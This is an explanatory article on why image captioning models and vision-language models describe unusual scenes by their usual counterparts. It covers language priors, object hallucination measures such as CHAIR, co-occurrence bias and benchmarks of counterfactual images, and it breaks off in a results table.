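# Why image captioning models misdescribe unlikely scenes, and whether the fault can be fixed

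## How a caption generator works and what makes a scene unlikely

An image captioning model, or caption generator, writes a sentence that describes a picture. It learns from large collections of pictures that already have descriptions. Blind and partially sighted people can use its captions to learn what images on the web show, and developers use them as training text for larger models. Caption generators handle ordinary photographs well but do worse on pictures whose contents seldom appear together, where they may describe the usual scene instead of the one shown.

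*Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) presents WHOOPS!, a set of 500 deliberately odd synthetic images. A human annotator described one of them as "Two walruses are swimming in the jungle". A model that defaulted to the usual setting would write "two walruses are swimming in the ocean". That second caption is invented for illustration, but BLIP-2 made a real error of the same sort. BLIP-2 is a vision-language model (VLM), meaning a language model that also accepts images. Given a picture of white ice skates on a wooden parquet floor, it identified the skates correctly but placed them "on an ice rink".

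### From picture to sentence

A caption generator has an encoder, which turns the pixels into numbers that summarise the picture, and a decoder, which turns those numbers into words, one after another. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes an early version of this design. Its encoder was a convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, and had already been trained to sort photographs into object classes. Its decoder was a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from each word to the next. The decoder received the image summary only once, before the first word, because feeding it in at every step made the network fit noise in the images and gave worse results. After that, the picture could influence the sentence only through the decoder's memory, which also had to hold information about the words already written.

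Training raises the probability of the caption that a person wrote for each image. The chain rule of probability splits that into one prediction per word:

P(S | I) = P(w₁ | I) × P(w₂ | I, w₁) × … × P(w_N | I, w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Here I is the image, S is the human caption, and w₁ to w_N are its words, the last being a marker that ends the sentence. In practice, training minimises the sum of −log P over the words, so each word adds a penalty that is small if the model gave that word a high probability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after "two walruses are swimming in the" a model gives "ocean" a probability of 0.60 and "jungle" 0.02. The penalty is about 3.9 if the next word in the human caption is "jungle" and about 0.5 if it is "ocean". The rare word would therefore produce the larger correction, but only if the training set contains such a picture.

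When the model captions a new image, it has no human caption to follow. The decoder picks a word, adds it to the sentence and predicts again. Vinyals and colleagues used a method called beam search, keeping the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step and taking the best complete one. Two candidates that differ only in their last word share all the earlier factors in the product, so the one with the more probable last word scores higher. In the invented example, the caption with "ocean" is thirty times as probable as the other.

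### What "trained on frequencies" means

Training pushes a caption generator's probabilities toward the frequencies in its data. The model cannot tell training cases apart when they have the same image summary and the same words so far. If word w comes next in a fraction f(w) of such cases, and the model gives it probability p(w), the average penalty over those cases is −Σ f(w) log p(w), which is lowest when p(w) = f(w).

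But these are conditional frequencies, which measure how often "ocean" comes next given this picture and the words so far, not how often it appears in captions overall. If the encoder could tell trees from open sea, and the training data included many walruses in both settings, nothing in the formula would favour "ocean" for a walrus in a jungle. But the data include almost no walruses in jungles, so the model has to generalise from similar pictures, some showing walruses with sea and ice and others showing jungles with, say, monkeys. The formula doesn't specify which of these pictures should determine the last word.

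Early captioners stayed close to their training sentences. In *Show and Tell*, the model's top caption was already in the training set 80% of the time, which Vinyals and colleagues put down to the small amount of data. They had 82,783 training images from MSCOCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with five human captions each. They also kept only words that occurred at least five times in the training captions, so the decoder could never produce a rarer word. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Regularisation for Recurrent Image Annotation*, pointed out that decoders of this type had to work out what is in the image while also learning which things go together. Cars appear with sky more often than with sea, and a model can use that to correct itself when it has mistaken the sky behind a car for water. The same correction would cause an error if the car really were in the sea.

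The best-known criticism of these systems came from Lake and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. They printed three captions from an open-source network of the period. One described a woman on horseback on a dirt road, another had an airplane "parked on the tarmac at an airport", and the third read "a group of people standing on top of a beach". The plane and beach pictures came from press agencies, which have little use for pictures of parked planes, so the plane caption was probably wrong. Lake and colleagues argued that the network often named the key objects correctly but missed the physical forces at work, the people's mental states, or what was causing what. They concluded that it had not built a causal model of the scene. Three chosen pictures can't show how often this happened, and that kind of network has since gone out of use. The criticism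 is still useful because it describes an error that a list of detected objects would not reveal, in which a caption names the right objects but gets the event wrong.

### How present-day models differ

Developers now usually start with a language model already trained on a large amount of text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, traces the move away from networks designed for one task and trained on fairly small datasets. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the three parts of today's common design. A pretrained vision encoder turns each small patch of the image into a vector. A small network called a projector then maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the results as if they were words in its prompt. In Google's Gemma 4 models, one image can take up as many as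 1,120 positions in the prompt, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The language model can draw on all of them for every word it writes, whereas the 2014 design supplied the image only once, at the start, as a single vector.

Training now runs in stages. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a first stage that adjusts only the projector. The next stage adjusts all the weights on about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words, and their image counterparts), including captions, web documents, video and plain text. The model then trains on roughly two trillion more, with greater emphasis on tasks such as counting and reading text in images. A further stage covers long inputs, then supervised fine-tuning on example responses teaches the model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning comes last. Some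 developers train one model from scratch on mixed images and text instead of assembling it from parts. *More Than Seeing* (2026) explains that even then, the penalty applies only to the text tokens.

Up to and including fine-tuning, the objective is still to make the next word of the training text more probable, as it was in 2014. But the model now learns word frequencies from different sources. Most of the language model's expectations come from text that never accompanied a picture. Some of the captions are also machine-written, since the Keye team had another model rewrite captions from the web.

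Reinforcement learning is a bigger departure. It scores whole captions that the model has produced, and the score need not depend on how closely they resemble a human's. *CCCaption* (2026) gives a reason for this change, which is that a model that imitates biased or incomplete reference captions cannot do better than they do. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) give each caption to a language model that cannot see the image and have it answer multiple-choice questions about the picture. The share of correct answers is the main part of the reward, so "swimming in the ocean" loses points on any question about where the walruses are, however common the phrase may be. Other VLMs write the questions, though, so a caption may not lose points for leaving out or misdescribing an oddity that those models miss. "Trained on frequencies" describes the 2014 captioner almost exactly, and it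 describes most of a 2026 VLM's training except for this last step.

### Four ways for a scene to be unlikely

Research on odd pictures tends to use "unusual", "counterintuitive" and "implausible" interchangeably, but a scene can be unlikely in at least four ways. It can be rare in the training data, which depends on the particular collection of images and text. It can be rare in the world. It can be implausible, meaning that it clashes with what a person with ordinary knowledge would expect, which depends partly on the person. Or it can be impossible because it breaks a law of nature. Only rarity in the training data directly affects the training penalty.

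Psychologists have studied the last boundary with sentences. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) give examples in which chilling a drink with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable. No photograph could show the third, so it matters little for captions. Participants readily told the impossible from the inconceivable but rated both as having almost no likelihood, so at least that distinction isn't simply a difference in likelihood. Frequency in text doesn't explain the categories either. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Is This Just Fantasy?* that, by Hu and colleagues' estimate, the sentences in all the categories occur about equally often in natural text.

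A language model's probabilities can fail to separate these properties. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared odd but possible sentences, such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", with impossible but on-topic ones, such as the same sentence ending in "brake". On pairs of this type, all the models they tested, which were base models without instruction tuning, gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time. Lepori and colleagues found that the internal activity of models with two billion or more parameters usually separated the categories better than sentence probabilities did. So a model may contain the information even when its word choices don't reflect it.

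The notions are easily merged when applied to pictures. A recent benchmark paper, *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026), groups a boat in a bathroom, a black banana and a glass of water floating in mid-air under the single heading "counterintuitive". Two of these examples, along with a square watermelon and the WHOOPS! picture of a lit candle in a sealed bottle, have quite different results on the four tests. The entries for training data are guesses based on what people tend to photograph.

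| Scene | Rare in training data | Rare in the world | Implausible | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in a bathroom | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Square watermelon | Less than its numbers suggest | Yes | To anyone who hasn't heard of it | No |
| Black banana | Probably | No | No | No |
| Lit candle in a sealed bottle | Probably | Yes | Yes, on reflection | Only if the flame lasts |

Whether the boat is unlikely depends on its size, since a toy boat in a bath is an everyday sight. Square watermelons exist because growers in Japan raise the fruit in boxes, and people photograph them because they are strange. The black banana hardly counts as a violation, since yellow bananas turn black if left out long enough, but people don't often photograph them. Bitton-Guetta and colleagues say only that the candle "would not stay lit for long", so an unedited photograph could show it before it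 goes out. Impossible things can also appear in a great many captioned pictures, as dragons do.

A rare-but-real scene, like the watermelon, is uncommon but does occur. A commonsense-violating scene, like the boat or the walruses, conflicts with ordinary knowledge of the physical or social world, whether or not someone could stage it. A caption generator should write down what is there in both cases, but the excuses for getting it wrong differ. Captioning a black banana as "a yellow banana" is a plain mistake about a household object, and it can't be excused by saying that the scene defies the laws of nature.

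### New combinations and new objects

Walruses in a jungle are also a different problem from an animal that is missing from the model's training data. *Deep Compositional Captioning* (2015) addressed the second problem. Image classifiers of the time could recognise thousands of kinds of object, but captioners could not write about an otter if no otter appeared in their caption data. Larger training sets greatly reduce this problem, because each new object needs only some examples of its own.

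Familiar parts can combine in so many ways that new combinations are hard to exhaust. The MSCOCO collection labels 80 kinds of object, which can form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, nearly one triple for every training image Vinyals and colleagues had. With 10,000 kinds of object there are about 50 million pairs, before counting colours, actions or places.

Researchers measured the effect by keeping some combinations of objects out of the training data. *Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding* (Atzmon, Berant and colleagues, 2016) tested models separately on new images of familiar scenes and on new combinations of known things. On the new combinations, a simple model that predicted the structure of the scene was about seven times as accurate as a leading recurrent captioner. *Neural Baby Talk* (2018) re-divided MSCOCO so that every kind of object appeared in training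 but the pairs in the test images were new. The models lost only two to three points on the usual scores. Much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the scoring. Standard scores count the words a caption shares with human captions, and a caption with one wrong noun still shares most of its words with them. *Neural Baby Talk* therefore added a measure of whether the caption named the new pair.

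*Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (2019) examined which part of the model was at fault. The study removed selected adjective–noun and noun–verb pairs from the training data but kept each word in other combinations. The captioning models then described the missing pairs poorly. The study attributed this mainly to the decoder, which gave low probability to word combinations absent from the training data.

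## How word statistics can outweigh the image

A decoder that gives an unfamiliar combination of words a low probability can still produce the right caption if the picture is clear enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence, determines how strong the evidence from the picture must be.

### Splitting a caption's probability in two

The probability that a caption s and an image I occur together is P(I) × P(s | I). It is also P(s) × P(I | s). Setting the two equal, dividing by P(I) and taking logarithms gives

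log P(s | I) = log P(s) + log [P(I | s) / P(I)]

The left side is the score that a caption generator gives a caption. On the right, log P(s) is the language prior, which measures how common the sentence is as a caption, whatever the picture. "Two walruses are swimming in the ocean" has a higher prior than the same sentence with "jungle" in place of "ocean". The other term measures how well the image supports the sentence. Its ratio is the probability of this image among pictures with caption s, divided by its probability among pictures in general. A ratio above 1 raises the caption's probability, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

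The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, whether or not the network computes the two terms separately. Researchers can still estimate both terms by scoring the caption twice, once with the picture and once without, because P(I | s) / P(I) equals P(s | I) / P(s). In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Lin, Chen and colleagues estimated the score without a picture by showing the model images of random noise, using no more than three on most benchmarks. The split also works for single words. *MASS* (2025) points out that a word can get a high probability just because it often followed the preceding words in training, whether or not it fits the picture.

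### The walrus calculation

When we compare two captions of the same image, P(I) cancels, so the odds between them are the prior odds multiplied by the evidence ratio. That ratio is P(I | s) for one caption divided by P(I | s) for the other.

Suppose captions placing walruses in the sea are 1,000 times as common as captions placing them in a jungle, and the picture of walruses in a jungle is clear enough to favour "jungle" by 10,000 to 1. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Combining the two correctly gives odds of 10,000 / 1,000, or 10 to 1, for "jungle".

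Suppose the model gives the image only half the weight it should. Halving the logarithm of a ratio means taking the ratio's square root, so the image's 10,000 to 1 shrinks to 100 to 1. The prior still favors "sea" by 1,000 to 1, so the combined odds flip to 10 to 1 for "sea".

| Case | Prior odds for "sea" | Evidence for "jungle", as weighted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, full weight | 1,000 to 1 | 10,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "jungle" |
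| Clear picture, half weight | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "sea" |
| Blurred picture, full weight | 1,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 for "sea" |

With these numbers, the caption flips when the weight on the image falls to 0.75, so the model can get the scene wrong without ignoring the picture. Counting the prior too heavily has the same effect. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of error by multiplying the true probability by an extra factor, P(s) raised to a power β. Here, any β above one third would make the model say the walruses are in the sea.

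In the bottom row, the picture is blurred and itself favours "jungle" by only 100 to 1. The model answers "sea" again, but this time its reasoning is correct. About ten in eleven walrus pictures with that much evidence for a jungle would show the sea, so "jungle" would usually be wrong. The model's fault in the middle row is giving clear evidence too little weight, not using a prior. A wrong answer that matches the model's expectation instead of the image is called a prior-following error. You can't tell from a single one whether the model underweighted clear evidence or reasoned correctly from weak evidence.

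A model can also weigh everything correctly but have the wrong prior for its task. Lin and colleagues show that when a caption's frequency in use differs from its frequency in training, the model's score should be multiplied by the ratio of the first to the second. In a collection of pictures chosen to be odd, such as WHOOPS!, those frequencies differ a great deal. If jungle walruses were as common as sea walruses in such a collection, the blurred picture's 100 to 1 evidence for "jungle" would be ample. So some failures on these collections come from a prior that would be reasonable for ordinary pictures. This doesn't explain failures on clear pictures, where the evidence should outweigh even the old prior.

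Whether the prior helps a model on a test depends on the test's false captions. In some benchmarks, the model must pick the true caption from a set in which the false ones are the same words shuffled. On one of these, BLIP (the predecessor of BLIP-2) picked the true caption 99.1% of the time when Lin and colleagues showed it only noise (chance is 20%). With false captions that read naturally, its accuracy without the picture fell to between 71 and 77% (chance is 50%). The prior can then mislead the model. If a picture shows people posing in a kitchen, for example, the prior slightly favors the false caption "people are cooking in a kitchen" over the true one, "people are posing in a kitchen".

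Lin and colleagues also suspected that BLIP overrates common captions on its own training data, where its prior should be right. Given a picture and 100 captions from that data, BLIP chose the right caption 59% of the time by raw probability and 94% after the researchers divided out the prior. This improvement doesn't quite show that BLIP overrates common captions, because even a model with perfect probabilities would do better after the division. Each caption in a matching test belongs to one picture, so a common caption is no more likely to be the answer than a rare one.

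### Why the most probable caption is often a generic one

A caption generator that picks the most probable caption adds a bias, even if its probabilities are right. If it gives "sea" a 60% probability for each of a hundred similar pictures, it will write "sea" a hundred times.

Differences in wording also affect which caption a model chooses. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 100 people describe a photograph of a boy with his arm in a cast. Ninety mention the cast, each in a different sentence, and ten write exactly "a boy with a skateboard". That sentence has a probability of 10%, while each of the others has 1%. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and picks the most probable sentence will therefore produce a caption that is true but not very informative, because it leaves out the cast that nearly everyone mentioned.

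*Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports that a leading captioner of the time gave sixteen different tennis photographs the same caption, about a man holding a racket on a court. The caption left out the type of court and what the player was doing, and got some facts wrong.

They also tested whether a captioner would score common but false captions above true ones. They took the five most frequent captions in the MSCOCO training set, including "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" (160 occurrences) and "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" (122). For each validation image, they kept only the captions that named at least one object missing from the picture, so all of these were false. A captioner called TopDown then scored them and the captions that people had written for the image. It gave one human caption, "a boy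 shows off his arm cast on his skateboard", an average log probability of −3.03 per word, or about 5% per word, and gave the false tennis caption a higher score for the same image. On 73% of the images, at least one false common caption scored higher than at least one true one.

The 73% sounds worse than it is, because each image had up to five false captions and about five true ones, and an image counted if any false caption outscored any true one. Any model also gives a tiny probability to a particular human sentence with unusual words, because people could have said the same thing in many other ways. And the captioner wasn't choosing between these sentences when it wrote its own, which might have been something generic but perhaps true, such as that the boy was riding a skateboard. Still, a false caption should score very low when the picture is clear, and the tennis sentence outscored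 an accurate one. Wang and colleagues attributed this to a strong language prior, and proposed re-ranking a model's candidate captions to reduce it.

The scores researchers used to compare captioners didn't discourage generic captions either. SPICE, one of the standard measures, checks which objects, attributes and relations a caption gets right, and gives as much credit for a tree as for a gazebo. Wang and colleagues built a system that recognised only ten common things, such as man, tree, wall and sky, and put the ones it found into a fixed sentence. It scored 0.11 on SPICE, while a captioner trained specifically to write distinctive captions scored 0.10.

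### Counting objects that are not in the picture

Generic captions are dull, but a false one can mislead a blind reader who has no way to check it. In 2018 the usual scores could not separate the two problems. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, therefore measured one kind of falsehood directly. Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image, and their measure, CHAIR, comes in two forms:

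CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

CHAIR uses MSCOCO's object labels and the human captions to identify the objects in a picture, with a list of synonyms that maps words such as "player" to "person". One captioner described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. One of the three objects it named was absent, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ was 0.33.

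On ordinary test images, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. The rate for TopDown rose from 8.4% to 11.3% when the test images showed pairs of objects that its training captions had never mentioned together. We would expect this rise if the model used word statistics to fill in what it failed to read from the picture.

Better scores on the standard measures did not guarantee fewer false objects. On CIDEr, a popular measure that counts shared word sequences, the caption with the imaginary bench scored 0.87 and a correct caption of the same picture scored 0.54. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioners before and after reinforcement learning that used CIDEr as the reward. The CIDEr score rose for all five, but hallucination rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell for one. TopDown had the largest increase; its CIDEr score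 rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with a false object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. In one model, training that rewarded captions for passing as human-written lowered both the CIDEr score and hallucination.

But searching for more probable captions generally reduced hallucination in models with ordinary training, even though it may make captions generic.

Rohrbach and colleagues asked which errors came from word statistics and which from misperception. They trained two reference models. One predicted which objects were in a picture from the picture itself. The other predicted the next word of a caption from the words so far, without the picture. For each false object in a caption, they checked which reference model predicted it. One captioning model produced "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The image model had predicted a bowl, broccoli,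 a carrot and a dining table, whereas "fork" was the language model's top prediction for the last word, so the error seems to have come from word statistics.

Rohrbach and colleagues applied the test to TopDown and four versions of it with parts removed, whose hallucination rates ranged from 10.8% to 25.7% of captions. Errors matched the language model in the versions that hallucinated most and the image model in those that hallucinated less. A simple captioner's errors shifted similarly during training, from matching the language model to matching the image model. The researchers inferred that captioners learn to write fluently before they learn to use the picture.

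This is good evidence that word statistics caused many of the errors, but it can't attribute every error to either word statistics or a failure to recognize what was in the image. The image model was trained on the same photographs, so it too could have learned to predict a fork next to broccoli. Objects and backgrounds can cause errors even without the influence of word statistics. An error that matches the image model's predictions may therefore come from a learned association rather than a failure of recognition.

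CHAIR also covers only a small part of what can go wrong. Walruses, jungles and oceans are not among the 80 kinds of object labelled in MSCOCO, so a caption that put the jungle walruses in the ocean would get a perfect score. CHAIR also ignores wrong colours and actions. A caption can also avoid hallucination by saying very little.

### Why errors come late in a caption

Rohrbach and colleagues found that false objects tended to come late in a caption, on average at the sixth word of nine. They also compared TopDown with a version they barred from naming absent objects. After the first false object, the rest of the sentence differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time, so one wrong word can lead to others.

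The two-term formula suggests that a word's position in the caption matters because the language prior for the next word becomes more specific as the caption grows. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) measured the image's influence by running LLaVA, an open VLM, with and without the image and comparing its predictions for the next word. The image made less difference further into a caption, and more false objects appeared. In one of the paper's examples, a model favours "fridge" in a kitchen scene although the object in the picture is a toaster.

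*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with log probabilities. On average, the image raised the log probability of the words LLaVA chose by 0.39 in the first half of a caption, but by only 0.07 in the second. For another model, Shikra, the increase fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

Some of this decline is harmless. Once a model has written "peanut bu", it can finish the word "butter" without the picture. And if it correctly wrote "kitchen" at the start, later predictions benefit from that visual evidence even without the image. Low dependence on the image is therefore a poor detector of false words. On 50 MSCOCO images, Zhao and colleagues' measure separated hallucinated objects from the rest with a score of 0.588, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

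Longer captions have more chances to include an error, though. LLaVA-1.5 still named an absent object in 50.5% and 53.0% of its captions with two decoding methods meant to reduce hallucination. Those captions were roughly ten times as long as the ones from 2018, so the rates per caption aren't comparable. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model, from 2023.

### How much weight newer models give the image

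The half weight in the walrus example was invented, but researchers have since fitted real weights to newer VLMs. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models a picture and a passage of text that supported different answers. The picture might show a blue sky while the passage described a grey one. They measured what each model answered from the question alone, from the text and from the picture, and then tried to predict its answer when it had everything at once:

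log odds = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

This is the walrus calculation with a passage of text added. It accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three of the models' preferences and 69% in the fourth. Setting the weights on text and image evidence both to 1, as a correct combination requires, gave clearly worse predictions. The models didn't all err in the same direction. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text evidence only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of image evidence, while Gemma 3 and the older Qwen2.5-VL gave it from about equal weight to 1.45 times as much. When Barua and colleagues blurred the picture, all the models' preferences moved toward the text, as they should.

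Even a model that favours the image can follow the text instead, because a passage that states the answer outright is strong evidence. With clean inputs, the text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture, so a model that follows the text hasn't necessarily given the picture too little weight. The prior had roughly its proper influence in three of the models. In Qwen3.5 it had too little, which is the reverse of the fault in the walrus example. But Barua and colleagues did not vary the prior separately from the evidence, so they didn't test what happens when a clear picture contradicts a strong expectation.

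*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares six open models with an ideal observer. Each model had to locate a marker on a ruled line, given an image with varying amounts of noise and a sentence stating a range. All six relied on the image more when it was more reliable, but most adjusted less than they should have. The average weight given to the image ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, while the ideal ranged from 0.15 to 0.54. Between 39% and 78% of the answers copied the midpoint of the stated range, so a fractional weight can be an average of cases where the model used the image and cases where it ignored it.

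The balance also depends on the task. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), five of six models moved away from damaged text more than from damaged images on arithmetic problems, but all six moved away from damaged images more on questions about charts. Accurate models can also weigh evidence poorly. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, found that capable models often relied more on their prior when images were blurred, as they should, but that GPT-5 Mini used the images inefficiently despite perfect accuracy with text.

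These experiments mostly set a picture against text in the prompt, but a caption generator's language prior comes from training. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also tests this prior, using photographs of recoloured objects, such as a purple banana, and asking for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object". On clean images, the six models reported the colour shown 64 to 79% of the time. Using the object's name instead of "the object" lowered the probability of the right colour by 4 to 9 percentage points. In five of the six models, the name's relative effect grew as the colour faded, as would be expected if the models used the prior sensibly. The comparison probably understates the prior's effect, since a model can recognise a banana without being told what it is.

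Of these tests, the one in *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to captioning. Five VLMs had to fill a blank in a caption. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The words alone suggest "volleyball". Across 2,839 such items, all five models made more errors when the text alone more strongly favoured a wrong word.

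Fang and colleagues then looked only at items where a model had correctly answered simple questions about the picture, such as whether the women were playing soccer. The models still filled the blank wrongly more often when the wrong word had an overwhelming prior, but the difference was only 2 to 8 percentage points, and accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model lost less accuracy. Small changes in wording could also change the answer. Replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" in a caption about a girl smelling a mushroom made the wrong word less likely without changing what the caption described. Fang and colleagues chose such pairs to demonstrate this effect, so the pairs don't show how often it occurs.

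## How familiar objects and surroundings mislead the model

Wrong expectations can come from an object the model has correctly recognised in the picture, as well as from the words it has already written. A model shown a skateboard without wheels may still report wheels, because almost every skateboard in its training pictures had them. Systems that wrote no sentences made the same kind of error.

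### Cows on beaches

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran photographs of cows through a commercial image tagger, a program that lists labels for a picture with a confidence for each. For a cow in a pasture, the tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also by the water, it listed "mammal" but not "cow". A tagger doesn't build a sentence word by word, so earlier words can't have caused these errors.

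Three chosen pictures show only that this can happen. Beery and colleagues measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they sense heat or movement. The background at each site hardly changes, so a classifier can learn it along with the animals. The team trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. It named the wrong animal in 19% of pictures from the familiar sites and 41% of those from the new ones. The mix of species was similar at the familiar and new sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

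When the researchers trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell sharply, to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. The background may still explain part of the remaining gap, since a rectangular crop keeps some of the background, but the lighting and cameras also differed between sites.

A program can also use information about context to find odd scenes. In *Context Models and Out-of-context Objects*, Choi, Torralba and Willsky (2012) built a model of context to detect objects that were out of context. They noted that researchers had mostly judged such models by how much they improved object recognition. Detecting out-of-context objects takes more than a list of things that go together, because the relations between them matter too. For example, a car hanging in the air above a road is out of context, even though cars and roads go together. Choi and colleagues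 found that information about physical support (what rests on what) helped with both recognizing objects and detecting those out of context.

### People rely on context too

In experiments in the 1970s and early 1980s, the psychologist Irving Biederman and his colleagues briefly showed people scenes. People were worse at identifying objects when the scene was jumbled or the object was out of place. *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) sums up many later studies as showing that people detect objects faster and more accurately against familiar backgrounds than unusual ones.

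Psychologists have disputed whether a familiar scene helps people see an object or only makes them readier to report whatever usually belongs there. Andrew Hollingworth, among others, argued for the second view. There is a similar ambiguity when a model describes what is typical of a scene instead of what the image shows.

Relying on context is usually sensible. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) gives the example of a partly hidden object, which people can often identify from the things around it. A model that ignored context would do worse on ordinary photographs.

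It is hard to say how far the comparison with people goes. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) tested people and models on the same pictures, some with an object pasted into the wrong surroundings, but it calls a completely fair comparison "close to impossible" because people have decades of visual experience.

### Computing what goes together

Co-occurrence is how often two things appear together in a collection of data. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, computed it from Visual Genome, a large set of photographs in which people have labelled the objects and the relations between them. For two objects A and B, they used

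P(B | A) = C(A and B) / C(A)

where C(A) is the number of images containing A, and C(A and B) counts the two together. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 400 images contain a skateboard, 2,000 contain wheels and 300 contain both. Then P(wheels | skateboard) is 300 / 400, or 0.75, while P(skateboard | wheels) is 300 / 2,000, or 0.15. A skateboard is a good reason to expect wheels, but wheels are a poor reason to expect a skateboard.

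Zhou and colleagues kept a pair of objects if it occurred at least 50 times and the larger of its two probabilities was at least 0.2. Skateboard and wheels would meet these criteria. Using the larger probability keeps pairs in which a rare object nearly always appears with a common one.

This measure can be high just because B is common. If 40% of all images contain a person, about 40% of images with a lamp will too, even if lamps and people are unrelated. Dividing P(B | A) by B's overall frequency would correct for this. In a collection of 100,000 images, the wheels in the example would score 0.75 / 0.02, or 37.5, and the person would score 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula omits this step, but they worked from pairs that annotators had linked by a relation, which should remove many accidental pairs. The counts also depend on the labelling, since the measured co-occurrence falls if an annotator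 marks a skateboard but not its wheels.

### Deleting an expected object

Zhou and colleagues then used an image editor to delete one object of a pair from each of 1,595 photographs, and people checked the results. One edited photograph shows a blue skateboard with no wheels lying on a carpet. The researchers wrote twelve questions for each picture. Those about the skateboard ranged from whether there were four wheels under it to what the wheels were made of, with "There are no wheels" among the options.

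Eleven open models that answered without written reasoning got between 29% and 65% of these questions right. Across all the tests, accuracy averaged 62% on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score 50%, and 22% when the model had to write a short answer. One model, asked about an empty baseball glove, described a ball with red stitching that was "slightly compressed from impact".

Some of these errors may come from the wording of the questions. Models did worst, at 32%, when a question offered a choice between the missing object and something absurd, such as "wheels or chicken wings". The right answer was "neither", so a model could fail just by accepting that one of the two must be there. Plain questions are a fairer test, and models averaged 58% on them. Reminding the models that skateboards usually have wheels raised accuracy to 69%, although the researchers meant the reminder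 to mislead, perhaps because the models treated it as a sign of a trick question.

ReactBench is good evidence that models report absent objects, but weaker evidence that co-occurrence is the reason. Zhou and colleagues deleted only objects that strongly co-occur with others, so we can't tell how often the models would have reported an object that seldom appears in such a scene. They also had a language model sort the wrong answers by the reasoning that came with them. It attributed 35% to the scene (a laptop on an office desk), 33% to an activity (a ball in a player's glove) and 27% to a visible object whose part was missing (the handle of a wok). But the researchers had told it that co-occurrence caused the errors and asked only which kind of co-occurrence it was, so these shares can't support the claim that co-occurrence was the cause.

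### Animals with an extra leg

Recognising an object can also call up facts about it, such as how many legs it has. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this with VLMBias, a set of 1,392 images. Most are counterfactual images, which are made or edited to show a familiar thing with one well-known detail changed. A caption can describe a five-legged dog without mentioning its legs, so the researchers asked the models to count.

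Earlier tests had often put the false expectation into the question itself. Vo and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." For most of the seven domains they changed one element:

- one more leg on 91 kinds of animal
- changed logos on cars and shoes, such as a fourth stripe on an Adidas shoe
- one star or stripe more or fewer on national flags
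- one piece missing or replaced on a chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) board
- one row or column more or fewer on a game board
- optical illusions, some redrawn so that the well-known answer is wrong
- a grid of dice or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern.

The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. On a check with 66 unaltered images, all five answered every question correctly. On the main test they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

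| Domain | Correct | Expected wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
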